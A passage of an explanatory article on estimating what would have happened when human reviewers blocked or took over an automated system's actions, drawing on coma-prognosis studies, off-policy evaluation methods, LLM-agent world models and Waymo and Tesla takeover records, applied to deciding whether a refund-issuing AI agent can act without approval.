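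An earlier clinical study had collected expert opinions on all 1,429 patients without a usable outcome. Three to five experts read an anonymised summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to leave hospital if life support had continued. They chose from seven categories, of which the lowest was no chance, the next was up to 1 per cent, and the highest was more likely than not.

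Most ratings were in the two lowest categories, but the experts often disagreed about whether the chance was above 1 per cent, a threshold that matters in decisions to continue treatment.

| Expert opinions | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All put the chance at 1 per cent or less | 518 | 36% |
| All put it above 1 per cent | 225 | 16% |
| Experts on both sides of 1 per cent | 686 | 48% |

A split between experts can reflect a small disagreement. For example, one might choose "up to 1 per cent" and another "1 to 5 per cent". But even a small difference could affect whether a hospital continues treatment.

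### Comparing predictions with the experts

Shen and colleagues converted each category to a number and averaged the experts' answers for each patient. They trained their model to predict the known outcomes while staying close to the expert averages for the other patients. The researchers could vary the weights on the expert averages and on known poor outcomes. They tested the model only on patients it hadn't trained on.

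| Training | Pairs ranked correctly, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts and poor outcomes | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on both | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three versions ranked patients with known outcomes equally well, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would see no difference. But for the other patients, the version trained on known outcomes estimated chances of recovery that differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average and were usually far higher. One likely reason is that 68 per cent of the patients with known outcomes had recovered, because most of those who died had no usable outcome. An approval log has a similar imbalance, since nearly every recorded outcome is harmless.

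Standard corrections barely reduced the gap. A different type of model, trained only on patients with known outcomes, had a gap of 40.5 points. Reweighting those patients to resemble the whole group reduced it to 39.0. Giving each patient with an unknown outcome the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one, a simple form of reject inference, reduced it to 37.6. Both methods were still far off if the experts were roughly right. The models used only a few early clinical measurements and lacked the recordings of brain activity that doctors often use.

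However, it is easy to get close to the experts' estimates. Assuming that none of these patients would have recovered reduced the gap to 14.0 points, slightly better than the 16.4 from training the same type of model on the experts' averages. But it made predictions less accurate for the patients whose outcomes were known. Predicting the group's average 68 per cent chance of recovery for each of them would have produced a squared error of about 0.22. The version with moderate weights did slightly worse, and the one with heavy weights did much worse because it also predicted low chances for patients who recovered.

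The expert opinions can't prove that these patients would have died anyway. Specialists have watched many similar patients die after treatment stopped, so they may share the pessimism that led to the original decisions. Several experts with the same training could all be wrong in the same direction. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the annotations as evidence of what experts believe, and don't claim that a model is more accurate because it agrees more closely with the experts.

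Hospitals could partly test the experts by asking them to estimate the chance of recovery for patients with known outcomes, without showing them the results. Experts who gave a 5 per cent chance to patients who recovered 20 per cent of the time would be too pessimistic. But accuracy on those patients wouldn't guarantee accuracy on patients whose outcomes are unknown, for the same reason that a credit score can be accurate for accepted applicants but not for refused ones.

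### When experts' agreement can replace an outcome

The experts in the coma study gave new opinions on old cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* instead proposes using the decisions experts made at the time, and treating a consistent verdict as the missing outcome. To find where experts agree, an analyst trains a model to predict whether an expert would accept each case. Where the predicted chance of acceptance is below a low threshold, such as 5 per cent, the analyst records the experts' verdict as the outcome. Elsewhere, the analyst uses the outcomes of the accepted cases.

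The researchers tried this on data from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. It barely changed the accuracy of predictions, probably because few decisions against investigating were predictable enough to meet the threshold. It helped much more on partly artificial data, in which the researchers had made confident decisions against investigating correct by design. That test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

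Most organisations have only one expert's decision on each case, so it is hard to see whether experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) measures how much each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction for a case. Experts probably agree if the model is confident and its prediction depends on many of them, but a prediction that depends on only one or two may just reflect one person's habit. The method doesn't require random assignment, so the retailer could use it even if some approvers handle only night-time complaints.

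De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that the recorded data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the consistent decisions fall more heavily on some groups, but they don't regard this check as conclusive.

Decision-makers may also agree because they follow the same rule. In the earlier paper's example, every judge would detain defendants who are ineligible for bail. Judges who follow that law aren't making independent predictions about whether each defendant would return to court. Similarly, if the retailer's policy forbids refunds over £500 to new bank accounts, ten approvers who all block them provide no more evidence of harm than the policy does. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had no such rule and each had checked the claims separately.

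### A second opinion on blocked actions

The retailer could ask a second reviewer, or another AI model, to judge whether each of the 40 stopped refunds would have done harm. Suppose the reviewer says 24 would have. Taken at face value, this gives a standalone error rate of 3.0 per cent. This is better evidence than applying the observed error rate to the stopped refunds, because the reviewer has looked at them.

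The retailer still needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong. It can mix in refunds that ran and whose results the audit established, and hide both the results and the approver's decisions. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the harmful refunds in this test and wrongly condemns 20 per cent of the harmless ones. If the same rates apply to the 40 interventions, then

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 24 / 40,

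which makes q about 57 per cent and the standalone error rate 2.9 per cent.

But the approver stopped the harmless refunds among the interventions because they looked suspicious, so the reviewer may find them suspicious too. If the reviewer wrongly condemns half of them, the same 24 verdicts imply that q is 25 per cent and the standalone error rate is 1.6 per cent. Nobody can tell from the log which estimate is right, because it has no outcomes for the refunds the approver stopped. An AI reviewer has the same limitation, and if it resembles the agent, it may also miss the mistakes the agent missed when writing the proposal.

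An investigator can measure the reviewer's accuracy on a sample of refund interventions, but the reviewer's accuracy on blocked changes to a live database may remain unknown unless someone tries some of those changes on a copy of the database.

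## News recommendations: reweighting logged choices to judge a new policy

A news website's log records whether a visitor clicked on the story they were shown, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is the same kind of gap as in a lender's log. But showing someone a dull story does little harm, so the website can choose stories at random for some visitors, which makes the missing outcomes much easier to estimate.

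*Off-policy evaluation* means using data collected under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. A policy gives each available action a probability in each situation. The manager faces this problem because the agent and the approver together produced the retailer's log, and the manager wants to know how the agent would do alone.

### Replay on Yahoo's front page

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested a method called replay on a panel of Yahoo's front page that prominently featured one story. In a contextual bandit problem, a system picks one action per case and sees only that action's result. Human editors maintained a pool of about 20 articles. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors and logged about 40 million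 events.

To score a new rule, the researchers went through the random visits in order and worked out which article the rule would have shown. If it was the article the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and counted any click. Otherwise they discarded it. The rule's estimated click rate was the number of clicks divided by the number of visits kept.

With 20 articles, a rule picks the randomly chosen article about 1 time in 20, so replay uses only about 5 per cent of the data. But the visits it keeps are a fair sample, because each visitor saw an article chosen at random. If an editor had matched stories to readers instead, the visits where the rule picked the logged article would include too many readers whom the editor expected to click.

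Over the same ten days, Yahoo served another group of visitors with an algorithm that showed whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed this algorithm's choices on the random visits and compared the resulting click rates with the live ones. They were very close, both for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and overall on each day. The error shrank as the number of visits grew, at about the rate the theory predicts. Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the paper reports them only as multiples of a hidden constant.

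The match needed one adjustment, which was to count consecutive views of a story by one person as a single visit. Visitors served by the live algorithm often saw the same story several times, and people may be less likely to click on a story they have already passed over.

They also tested three algorithms that kept learning from clicks. These live results were harder to interpret because business rules that the log didn't record sometimes overrode the algorithms, for example by forcing an article to appear at a certain time. The researchers divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live one for each day, then checked whether the ratios for different algorithms moved together. A slope of 1 between two algorithms' ratios would suggest that the business rules affected both about equally. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 for a simple and a more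 personalised one over 18 days. Replay was therefore a good guide to which algorithm was better, although a slope of 1.113 means it could still misrank two algorithms that perform similarly.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Replay in this form needs every article to have had the same chance of appearing. *Inverse propensity weighting* also works when the chances were unequal, as long as the analyst knows them. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the formula

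estimated average outcome = (1/n) × sum over all cases of [ν(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r.

Here x is the recorded situation, a is the action taken, and r is its outcome. The old rule took that action with probability μ, and the new rule would take it with probability ν.

Among cases with the same x, the old rule took action a in a share μ, and the new rule would take it in a share ν. Giving each case where the old rule took a a weight of ν/μ makes their total share μ × ν/μ = ν, so each action counts as often as the new rule would have chosen it.

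Suppose a website randomly shows a sports story to 80 of 100 visitors and a science story to the other 20. The sports story gets 8 clicks and the science story gets 4. A new rule would show each story half the time, so each sports click gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each science click gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted total is 5 + 10, or 15 clicks per 100 visitors. This is correct because the click rates were 10 and 20 per cent, and the new rule would show each story to 50 visitors.

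For the refund agent, the old rule is the agent plus the approver, and the new rule is the agent alone. Let π be the probability that the agent proposes a particular refund, and p the probability that the approver passes it unchanged. Under the old rule, the refund runs as written with probability π × p. Under the new rule, it runs with probability π. The weight is therefore π / (π × p), or 1/p. The agent's own probabilities cancel, so the retailer doesn't need to know them unless it also changes the agent. Using S and Y(1) as before,

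estimated standalone error rate = (1/n) × sum over all proposals of S × Y(1) / p.

Suppose the agent proposes 400 large refunds and approvers approve one in four. Each of the 100 approved refunds then counts four times. If 5 of them did harm, the estimate is 20 harmful refunds in 400, or 5 per cent.

The estimate becomes erratic when p is small. If approvers allow only 10 of 1,000 refunds to new bank accounts, each of the 10 has a weight of 100. The estimated harm rate is then 10 per cent if one of them is harmful and zero if none is.

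*Doubly robust* estimators reduce this problem by adding a model that predicts the outcome of every action the new rule would take. The analyst then uses the weighted log to correct the predictions. For each refund proposal, the estimate is the predicted harm plus (S/p) × (actual harm − predicted harm). Suppose the model predicts harm from 4 per cent of the 400 large refunds, or 16. That rate implies 4 harmful refunds among the 100 that ran, but there were 5. The extra one counts four times, which raises the total from 16 to 20. Dudík and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are accurate. It also usually varies less than an estimate from weighting alone, because the large weights apply only to the model's errors.

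### Why an approver is not a lottery

Yahoo's software chose articles at random, so the probability of showing a given article was known to be 1 in 20 and didn't depend on the visitor. An approver who passes one large refund in four isn't choosing which ones to pass at random.

Suppose she blocked the other 300 large refunds because of warehouse tips that the log doesn't record, and 180 of them would have done harm. The true error rate for large refunds is then 185 in 400, or 46 per cent. The weighted estimate is still 5 per cent, because it uses each refund that ran to represent three blocked ones that it doesn't resemble.

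Weighting, like the methods lenders use for refused applicants, relies on outcomes being missing at random. Dudík and colleagues build this assumption into their setup, in which the outcome depends only on the recorded situation, the action and chance. A doubly robust estimator protects against a mistake in either its predictions or its probabilities. However, both rely on the same assumption, so an unrecorded reason for blocking an action affects them both.

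If the retailer logged everything the approver knew, hidden reasons would no longer bias the weighting. But if her decisions can be predicted perfectly from the record, p is 1 for every refund she passed and 0 for every refund she blocked, so the passed refunds can't stand in for the blocked ones. Weighting can fill in missing outcomes only where approvers sometimes pass and sometimes block the same kind of proposal for reasons unrelated to harm, such as which approver was on duty.

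### When approvers never let an action through

The retailer's approvers never pass refunds of over £500 to new bank accounts, so for these refunds p is zero and the weight 1/p is undefined. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) study this failure in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. The old rule has *support* for the new one if, in every situation, it had some chance of taking any action the new rule might take.

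An analyst may not notice that support is missing, because a refund that never ran adds nothing to the sum and so never causes a division by zero. The estimate therefore treats the refund's outcome as zero, which in a harm column means harmless. If 10 of the agent's 1,000 proposals are such refunds, the weighted estimate counts all 10 as safe.

The same error can distort a choice between two agents. If one version proposes many more of the refunds that approvers never pay, these add nothing to its measured harm, so it could look safer than the other. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with scores that run from −1 to 0. If a good rule scores −0.1, a bad one scores −0.7, and at least 60 per cent of the bad rule's choices lack support, weighting may select the bad rule even with unlimited data. In their experiments, shifting all the scores from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0 greatly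 worsened the rules that simple weighting selected, although the shift did not change which actions were best.

The weights also provide a check for actions without support, because the mean weight plus the share of the new rule's actions without support provably equals 1 on average. If the mean of S/p over all the agent's proposals is about 0.99, then about 1 per cent of them had no chance of running. The check works well when the probabilities are known, but when the retailer has to estimate them from the log, the result depends on how it groups the proposals. If large refunds to new accounts never run, grouping them with all other large refunds would still give them a positive estimated probability, and the check would miss them.

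### Three responses to missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a new rule when some actions have no support in the logs. Each has an equivalent in deciding what an agent may do without human approval.

An organisation can restrict the new rule to actions with support in the log. For the retailer, this means letting the agent pay only ordinary refunds without human approval. The log then has outcomes for every kind of refund the agent pays on its own, although hidden reasons for approval can still bias the estimate.

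This approach did poorly in the researchers' tests, probably because it ruled out some of the best actions. That matters less for an approval queue, where an action without support can still go ahead if a person approves it, although the review takes staff time and delays the action.

Another option is to extrapolate the missing outcomes. The cautious version counts all 10 unsupported refunds as harmful, which adds 1 percentage point to the error rate. A less cautious version trains a model on the actions that ran and uses its predictions for the rest. A doubly robust estimator does this automatically for an action with no logged outcomes, because it has no data with which to correct the model's prediction. The manager would then be granting permission based on predictions that they can't check against the log.

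In tests on labelled images and credit-card records, using predictions often worked better than assuming the worst case. But the rules that relied on predictions got much worse when the researchers trained the prediction model on fewer of the available inputs. A model trained on an approval log is also missing inputs if it doesn't have the facts that led approvers to refuse.

The third approach considers only rules that take unsupported actions no more than a fixed share of the time. For example, the retailer might promote a version of the agent only if at most 1 per cent of its proposals are of a kind that approvers never pass. Those refunds could then change the error rate by at most 1 percentage point, whatever their outcomes. The retailer could measure this share by running the new version on old complaints without paying any refunds. It would still need a separate cap on losses.

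Sachdeva and colleagues recommend this third approach. It performed well on both datasets, and because it doesn't use a prediction model, removing that model's inputs had no effect on it. But their tests measured how good a rule each method selected, whereas a manager deciding on one agent needs an accurate error rate for that agent.

A later paper, *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), proposes trying the unsupported actions live and using the log for all the others, and aims to make as few live trials as possible. This suits a website choosing articles, and perhaps a retailer issuing small refunds, but no organisation would delete a live database as a trial.

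### Bounds from similar actions

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the worst-case bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. More exactly, the average outcome can't change by more than a chosen amount L for each unit of distance between two cases:

|m(x₁) − m(x₂)| ≤ L × distance(x₁, x₂).

Here m(x) is the average outcome of an action in situation x. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For an unsupported case x, each supported case z then gives a range:

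m(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(z) + L × distance(x, z).

The analyst combines these ranges by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Suppose approvers sometimes allow refunds of up to £500 to new accounts, and 5 per cent of the £500 refunds do harm. The retailer assumes the harm rate changes by at most 2 percentage points for each extra £100. For simplicity, the table uses only the range calculated from the £500 refunds.

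| Refund to a new account | Distance from £500 | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| £600 | £100 | 3 to 7% |
| £1,000 | £500 | 0 to 15% |
| £2,500 | £2,000 | 0 to 45% |
| £5,500 | £5,000 | 0 to 100% |

The range widens with distance until it gives no information. If the retailer sets no limit on how quickly the harm rate can change, the method gives the worst-case bounds for every unsupported refund.

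The log can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues tested this on data about yeast, where they knew every outcome and hid some of them. They counted the bounds as successful if they contained the true value to within 0.01. With L set at 2, the bounds succeeded in 86 per cent of samples of 5,000 cases, but in only about 10 per cent of samples of 10,000. In most of the larger samples, the method couldn't produce any bounds because the average outcome changed faster than L allowed, even among the supported cases. With L at 4, the success rate rose from 68 per cent in samples of 1,000 to 98 per cent in samples of 10,000.

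That check covers only the region where outcomes exist. If approvers refuse everything over £500 because a known fraud scheme usually involves £600 claims, the harm rate may jump just above £500, where the log has no outcomes. The bounds also depend on the harm rate estimated for the supported refunds, and hidden reasons for approval can bias that estimate before any extrapolation.

Khan and colleagues also consider assuming that the average outcome moves in only one direction as a variable increases. For example, if larger refunds are never safer, at least 5 per cent of refunds over £500 would do harm, but the assumption gives no upper limit on that share.

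### Weights over many steps

Each step of an episode has its own weight, and the weight of the whole episode is the product of these:

episode weight = [ν(a₁)/μ(a₁)] × [ν(a₂)/μ(a₂)] × ... × [ν(aₜ)/μ(aₜ)].

When the only change is to remove the approver, each ratio is 1/p, and only episodes without any intervention count. This has an advantage over weighting single proposals because no correction in these episodes changed what the agent did next, so it could have reached the later steps alone.

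But untouched episodes become rare as tasks get longer. The table assumes that approvers pass every proposal with the same probability.

| Steps | Untouched episodes per 1,000, if approvers pass 96% | Weight of each | Untouched episodes per 1,000, if approvers pass 80% | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 1.04 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 665 | 1.5 | 107 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 442 | 2.3 | 12 | 87 |
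| 50 | 130 | 7.7 | 0.01 | 70,000 |

With 20 steps and 80 per cent approval, about 12 untouched episodes represent all 1,000. One more bad outcome among them would raise the estimated failure rate by almost 9 percentage points. With 50 steps, the retailer would need about 70,000 episodes to expect a single untouched one. At 96 per cent approval, the method stays usable for much longer episodes, but the untouched ones are still those in which the approver never saw a reason to object.

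Li and colleagues describe another difficulty with evaluating systems whose later choices depend on earlier events. In their example, an algorithm picks one of two articles to show everyone, based on a random feature of the first visitor. One article always gets a click and the other never does. The algorithm's expected click rate is 50 per cent, but any single replay gives either 0 or 100 per cent, however many visits it includes. Averaging many separate replays solves this. Similarly, one long episode can't replace many independent ones when evaluating an agent.

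The weights get much more extreme when an organisation evaluates a different language model from the one that produced the log. The agents' own probabilities no longer cancel, and two models can give very different probabilities to the same text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found that the weights for whole episodes spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On a question-answering task where scores run from 0 to 1, a doubly robust estimator produced values as large as 6 × 10²⁰.

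### Simulating the environment with a learned model

Liu and colleagues avoid these weights by training a *world model*, a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. They train it on recorded episodes from other agents, then let the new agent act inside the simulation:

1. The world model starts from a real opening observation, such as a shop's home page, stored as a short list of numbers.
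2. An adapter converts the numbers into a form that the new agent can read, and the agent chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the next observation by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the history and the chosen action. This technique is called diffusion.
4. The process repeats until the model predicts that the episode has ended. Another part of the model predicts the score.

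The researchers averaged at least 32 simulated episodes for each estimate. They also steered the simulation towards observations that made the agent's own later actions more probable. This could distort the results, because in a real environment what happens next doesn't depend on what the agent is likely to do afterwards. But on a simulated shopping site, ranking performance fell sharply without the steering.

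The tests covered four benchmarks: answering questions by searching for information (HotpotQA), science experiments in a text-based world (ScienceWorld), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For most comparisons, the researchers made five versions of one agent by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real benchmark, then checked whether the world model ranked the versions in the same order.

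It usually did, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The best older method averaged 0.48. But five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, so the correlations are imprecise. Single simulation runs were also unreliable. For one ALFWorld agent, the correlation was 0.80 after averaging five runs but ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 in the separate runs.

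The estimated scores themselves were far too high.

| Agent tested on | Real score, normal agent | Estimated score | Real score, all actions random | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.54 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.78 |
| WebShop | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

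In the household tasks, random actions never succeeded in 72 real episodes, but the world model gave them a score of 0.78, possibly because only about 4 to 13 per cent of the recorded episodes succeeded and the researchers repeated the successful ones five times in the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured ranking, not the accuracy of the scores. A manager could use such a ranking to decide which agent to test first, but not to decide whether an agent's error rate is low enough for it to act alone.

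The world model can also predict only the consequences it can infer from its training data. For three of the benchmarks, its list of possible actions was drawn from those that had run in the recorded episodes, up to 256. If approvers had blocked every attempt to delete a database table, deletion would not be on the list and the model would have no recorded result to learn from, so it would have to predict the result from other actions. The researchers say their tests don't cover agents whose behaviour falls completely outside the recorded data.

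Rewritten actions have the same problem. In an ALFWorld episode, the agent wrote an instruction to go to the rubbish bin, where it already was. The software couldn't match this to an allowed action and sent the agent to a cabinet instead. Liu and colleagues correctly trained the world model on the action that ran, so it learned what happens after going to the cabinet. Similarly, a world model trained on the retailer's log would learn the effects of the approver's £40 refund, not the £180 refund the agent proposed.

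A simulator built on a general language model might correctly predict that deleting a table destroys data. But its general training wouldn't have covered which of the retailer's services depended on that table, and the log would have no outcome to check its prediction against. Running the blocked action in a copy of the system, restored to the moment before the approver stepped in, would produce an outcome that could be observed.

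## Self-driving cars: simulating what the safety driver prevented

Companies that test self-driving cars usually begin with a trained safety driver who takes over from the software if something looks wrong. After a takeover, as after a blocked proposal, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, in this case whether the car would have crashed. But a car's next few seconds are much easier to predict than a borrower's next five months, so Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used simulation to estimate the missing outcomes.

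### What a count of takeovers leaves out

The crash rate of the software alone would be roughly

(crashes that happened + takeovers × share that would have ended in a crash) / miles driven.

The share of takeovers that prevented a crash is unknown, like q in the refund example. Suppose one fleet has 1,000 takeovers per million miles, and 1 in 1,000 of them prevented a crash. A second fleet has 50 takeovers per million miles, and 1 in 10 of them prevented a crash. Safety drivers then prevented 1 crash per million miles in the first fleet and 5 in the second. If both fleets had the same number of real crashes per million miles, the first has the safer software, even though it had twenty times as many takeovers.

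Takeover counts also depend on how cautious the drivers are and on what the company counts as a takeover. Waymo's report includes every time automated driving was switched off, while some Californian regulations cover only certain safety-relevant cases. A falling count could mean that the software has improved or that the drivers have stopped paying attention, just as a tired approver approves more of an agent's actions.

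### Waymo's simulated contacts in Phoenix

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles they drove with nobody at the wheel from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars used roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and didn't run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms.

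For each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car would have done next:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and gives the driving software the recorded sensor readings.
2. The software drives for a few seconds. The simulator checks whether the car's path ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If the paths overlap, a model of human braking and swerving replaces the other person's recorded path, and the simulator checks again.
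4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car hit.

Waymo needs the third step because the other person was reacting to the safety driver, not to the software. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. If the simulator replayed that car's recorded path, the car would run into the slowing Waymo, although a real driver would probably have braked.

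In Waymo's models, people react when events differ from their expectations. They brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of what people and vehicles can do. Waymo set the models' parameters using recordings of real collisions and near misses, and it has separate models for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each model produces a single response to a given situation, although real drivers vary and some are looking at their phones. One of the most serious simulated crashes involved a car coming the wrong way at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and wouldn't react, so in the simulation the car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph. A driver who noticed in time might have avoided the crash.

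The method uses the reaction models only when the paths overlap, so they can remove a contact from the count but can't add one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some cases with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision without the takeover, for example if the other driver had been distracted.

| Severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
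| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality. In both, the safety driver took over but couldn't avoid the contact, and the simulated contact with the software alone was slightly worse. The cars therefore had 20 real contacts, and the simulation raised the total to 47. Of the simulated contacts, 45 per cent carried a risk of injury, against 22 per cent of the real ones. If the simulations were right, the missing outcomes were worse than the recorded ones, as one would expect when attentive people choose when to step in.

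In simulation, more than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact. Since 27 led to contact, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Without the simulation, the worst-case bounds would run from 20 contacts to more than 27,000. The estimate of 47 therefore depends heavily on the simulation being accurate for the takeovers where it showed no contact. If 1 in 1,000 of those would in fact have led to contact, the true total would include at least 27 more contacts.

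Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was driving at the time. The newest version would probably have had fewer contacts, but the engineers had used those takeovers to improve it, so its result could have been misleading. The retailer could make this mistake by editing its agent's instructions after each blocked refund, then testing the new version on the same refunds and reporting the result as the agent's error rate.

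The absence of serious crashes is weak evidence of safety. On Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, average human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.6 over the 6.1 million miles in the 2020 report. An average driver would therefore have had a better than even chance of having none over that distance. Schwall and colleagues agree that this is too few miles to draw conclusions about the most severe crashes.

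### The record with nobody at the wheel

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury. The company calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The comparison covers only surface streets, and analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars use only roads that have been mapped in advance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury.

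Airbag crashes in Phoenix allow a rough comparison with the supervised record.

| Phoenix record | Miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers, 2019, real only | 6.1 million | 2 | 0.33 |
| Safety drivers, 2019, real and simulated | 6.1 million | 7 | 1.15 |
| Driverless, to June 2026 | 92.1 million | About 28 | 0.30 |

The fall from 1.15 to 0.30 could be due to better software, a pessimistic simulation or both. The real crashes from 2019 give almost the same rate as the driverless service, which might suggest that the simulation was too pessimistic. But that rate is based on two crashes and is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.04 to 1.2 per million miles. More importantly, the software and the area the cars covered both changed a great deal between 2019 and the driverless service.

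Collisions at intersections show the same difficulty. The supervised record has five airbag crashes, or 0.8 per million miles, in which another vehicle turned or drove across the Waymo's path. Four of the five were simulated. Across all its cities, Waymo's driverless cars have had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, or 0.04 per million miles, though the two categories don't match exactly. Waymo adds every takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later software. The 2019 simulations may therefore have predicted crashes accurately and also helped engineers prevent them.

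A fair test of the simulation would compare the same software with and without safety drivers, on the same roads in the same period. The 2020 report comes closest, with 65,000 driverless miles and one collision. That is a rate of 15 collisions per million miles (95 per cent range 0.4 to 86), compared with about 7.5 for the supervised miles when simulated contacts are included. The driverless mileage was far too small to show whether the simulation was right.

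The supervised record was a better guide to some types of crash than others. It had no real or simulated collisions with fixed objects, and the driverless cars have since had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, compared with about 54 expected for human drivers. But in 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over a software fault that made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. A clean record for one software version in one area didn't rule out such collisions later.

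### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla began removing its safety monitors more recently and after much less supervised driving. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a monitor in each car, and started testing cars without one that December. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, from early 2026, cites a tracking website that had found only eight such cars, about half of which hadn't been seen for a month. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reports that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

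Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to the regulator by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, a reposted trade article, estimates that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. It compares this with Tesla's figure for human drivers of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is weak because robotaxi companies must report even slight damage. In two of the five latest crashes, the car had backed into something at 1 or 2 mph, and many human drivers would never report such collisions.

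The article also points out that the monitors probably prevented other crashes, but the crash reports can't show how many. Without a record of takeovers and an estimate of what each one prevented, the 14 crashes show only how the software and monitors performed together.

The crash counts may not even give a minimum for the software alone, because people caused some of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two that happened while a remote operator was driving. In one, the monitor asked for help, and the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. Nobody knows what the software would have done, so counting that crash against it blames the software for a person's action, the reverse of crediting an agent with an approver's £40 refund.

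Removing the monitor from the car doesn't end human intervention. Jalopnik notes that a monitor might follow in another car, and remote operators can still take over. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in later crash reports and claims that robotaxi crashes rose faster than mileage. Even a service with no monitor on board can therefore have missing outcomes, and a company would need to log remote takeovers as carefully as a safety driver's.

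### Why mistakes can multiply without corrections

Waymo simulated only a few seconds after each takeover. On the road, once the safety driver hands back control, the software continues from a position that the driver made safe. If the software drifts into the wrong lane and the driver steers back, it may drive the next mile without error, but it might never have reached that mile without the correction.

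Research on imitation learning shows how much this can matter. In its simplest form, a program learns by copying recordings of an expert, so it sees only the situations that the expert's choices lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its extra cost when it acts alone can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

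J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T² × ε.

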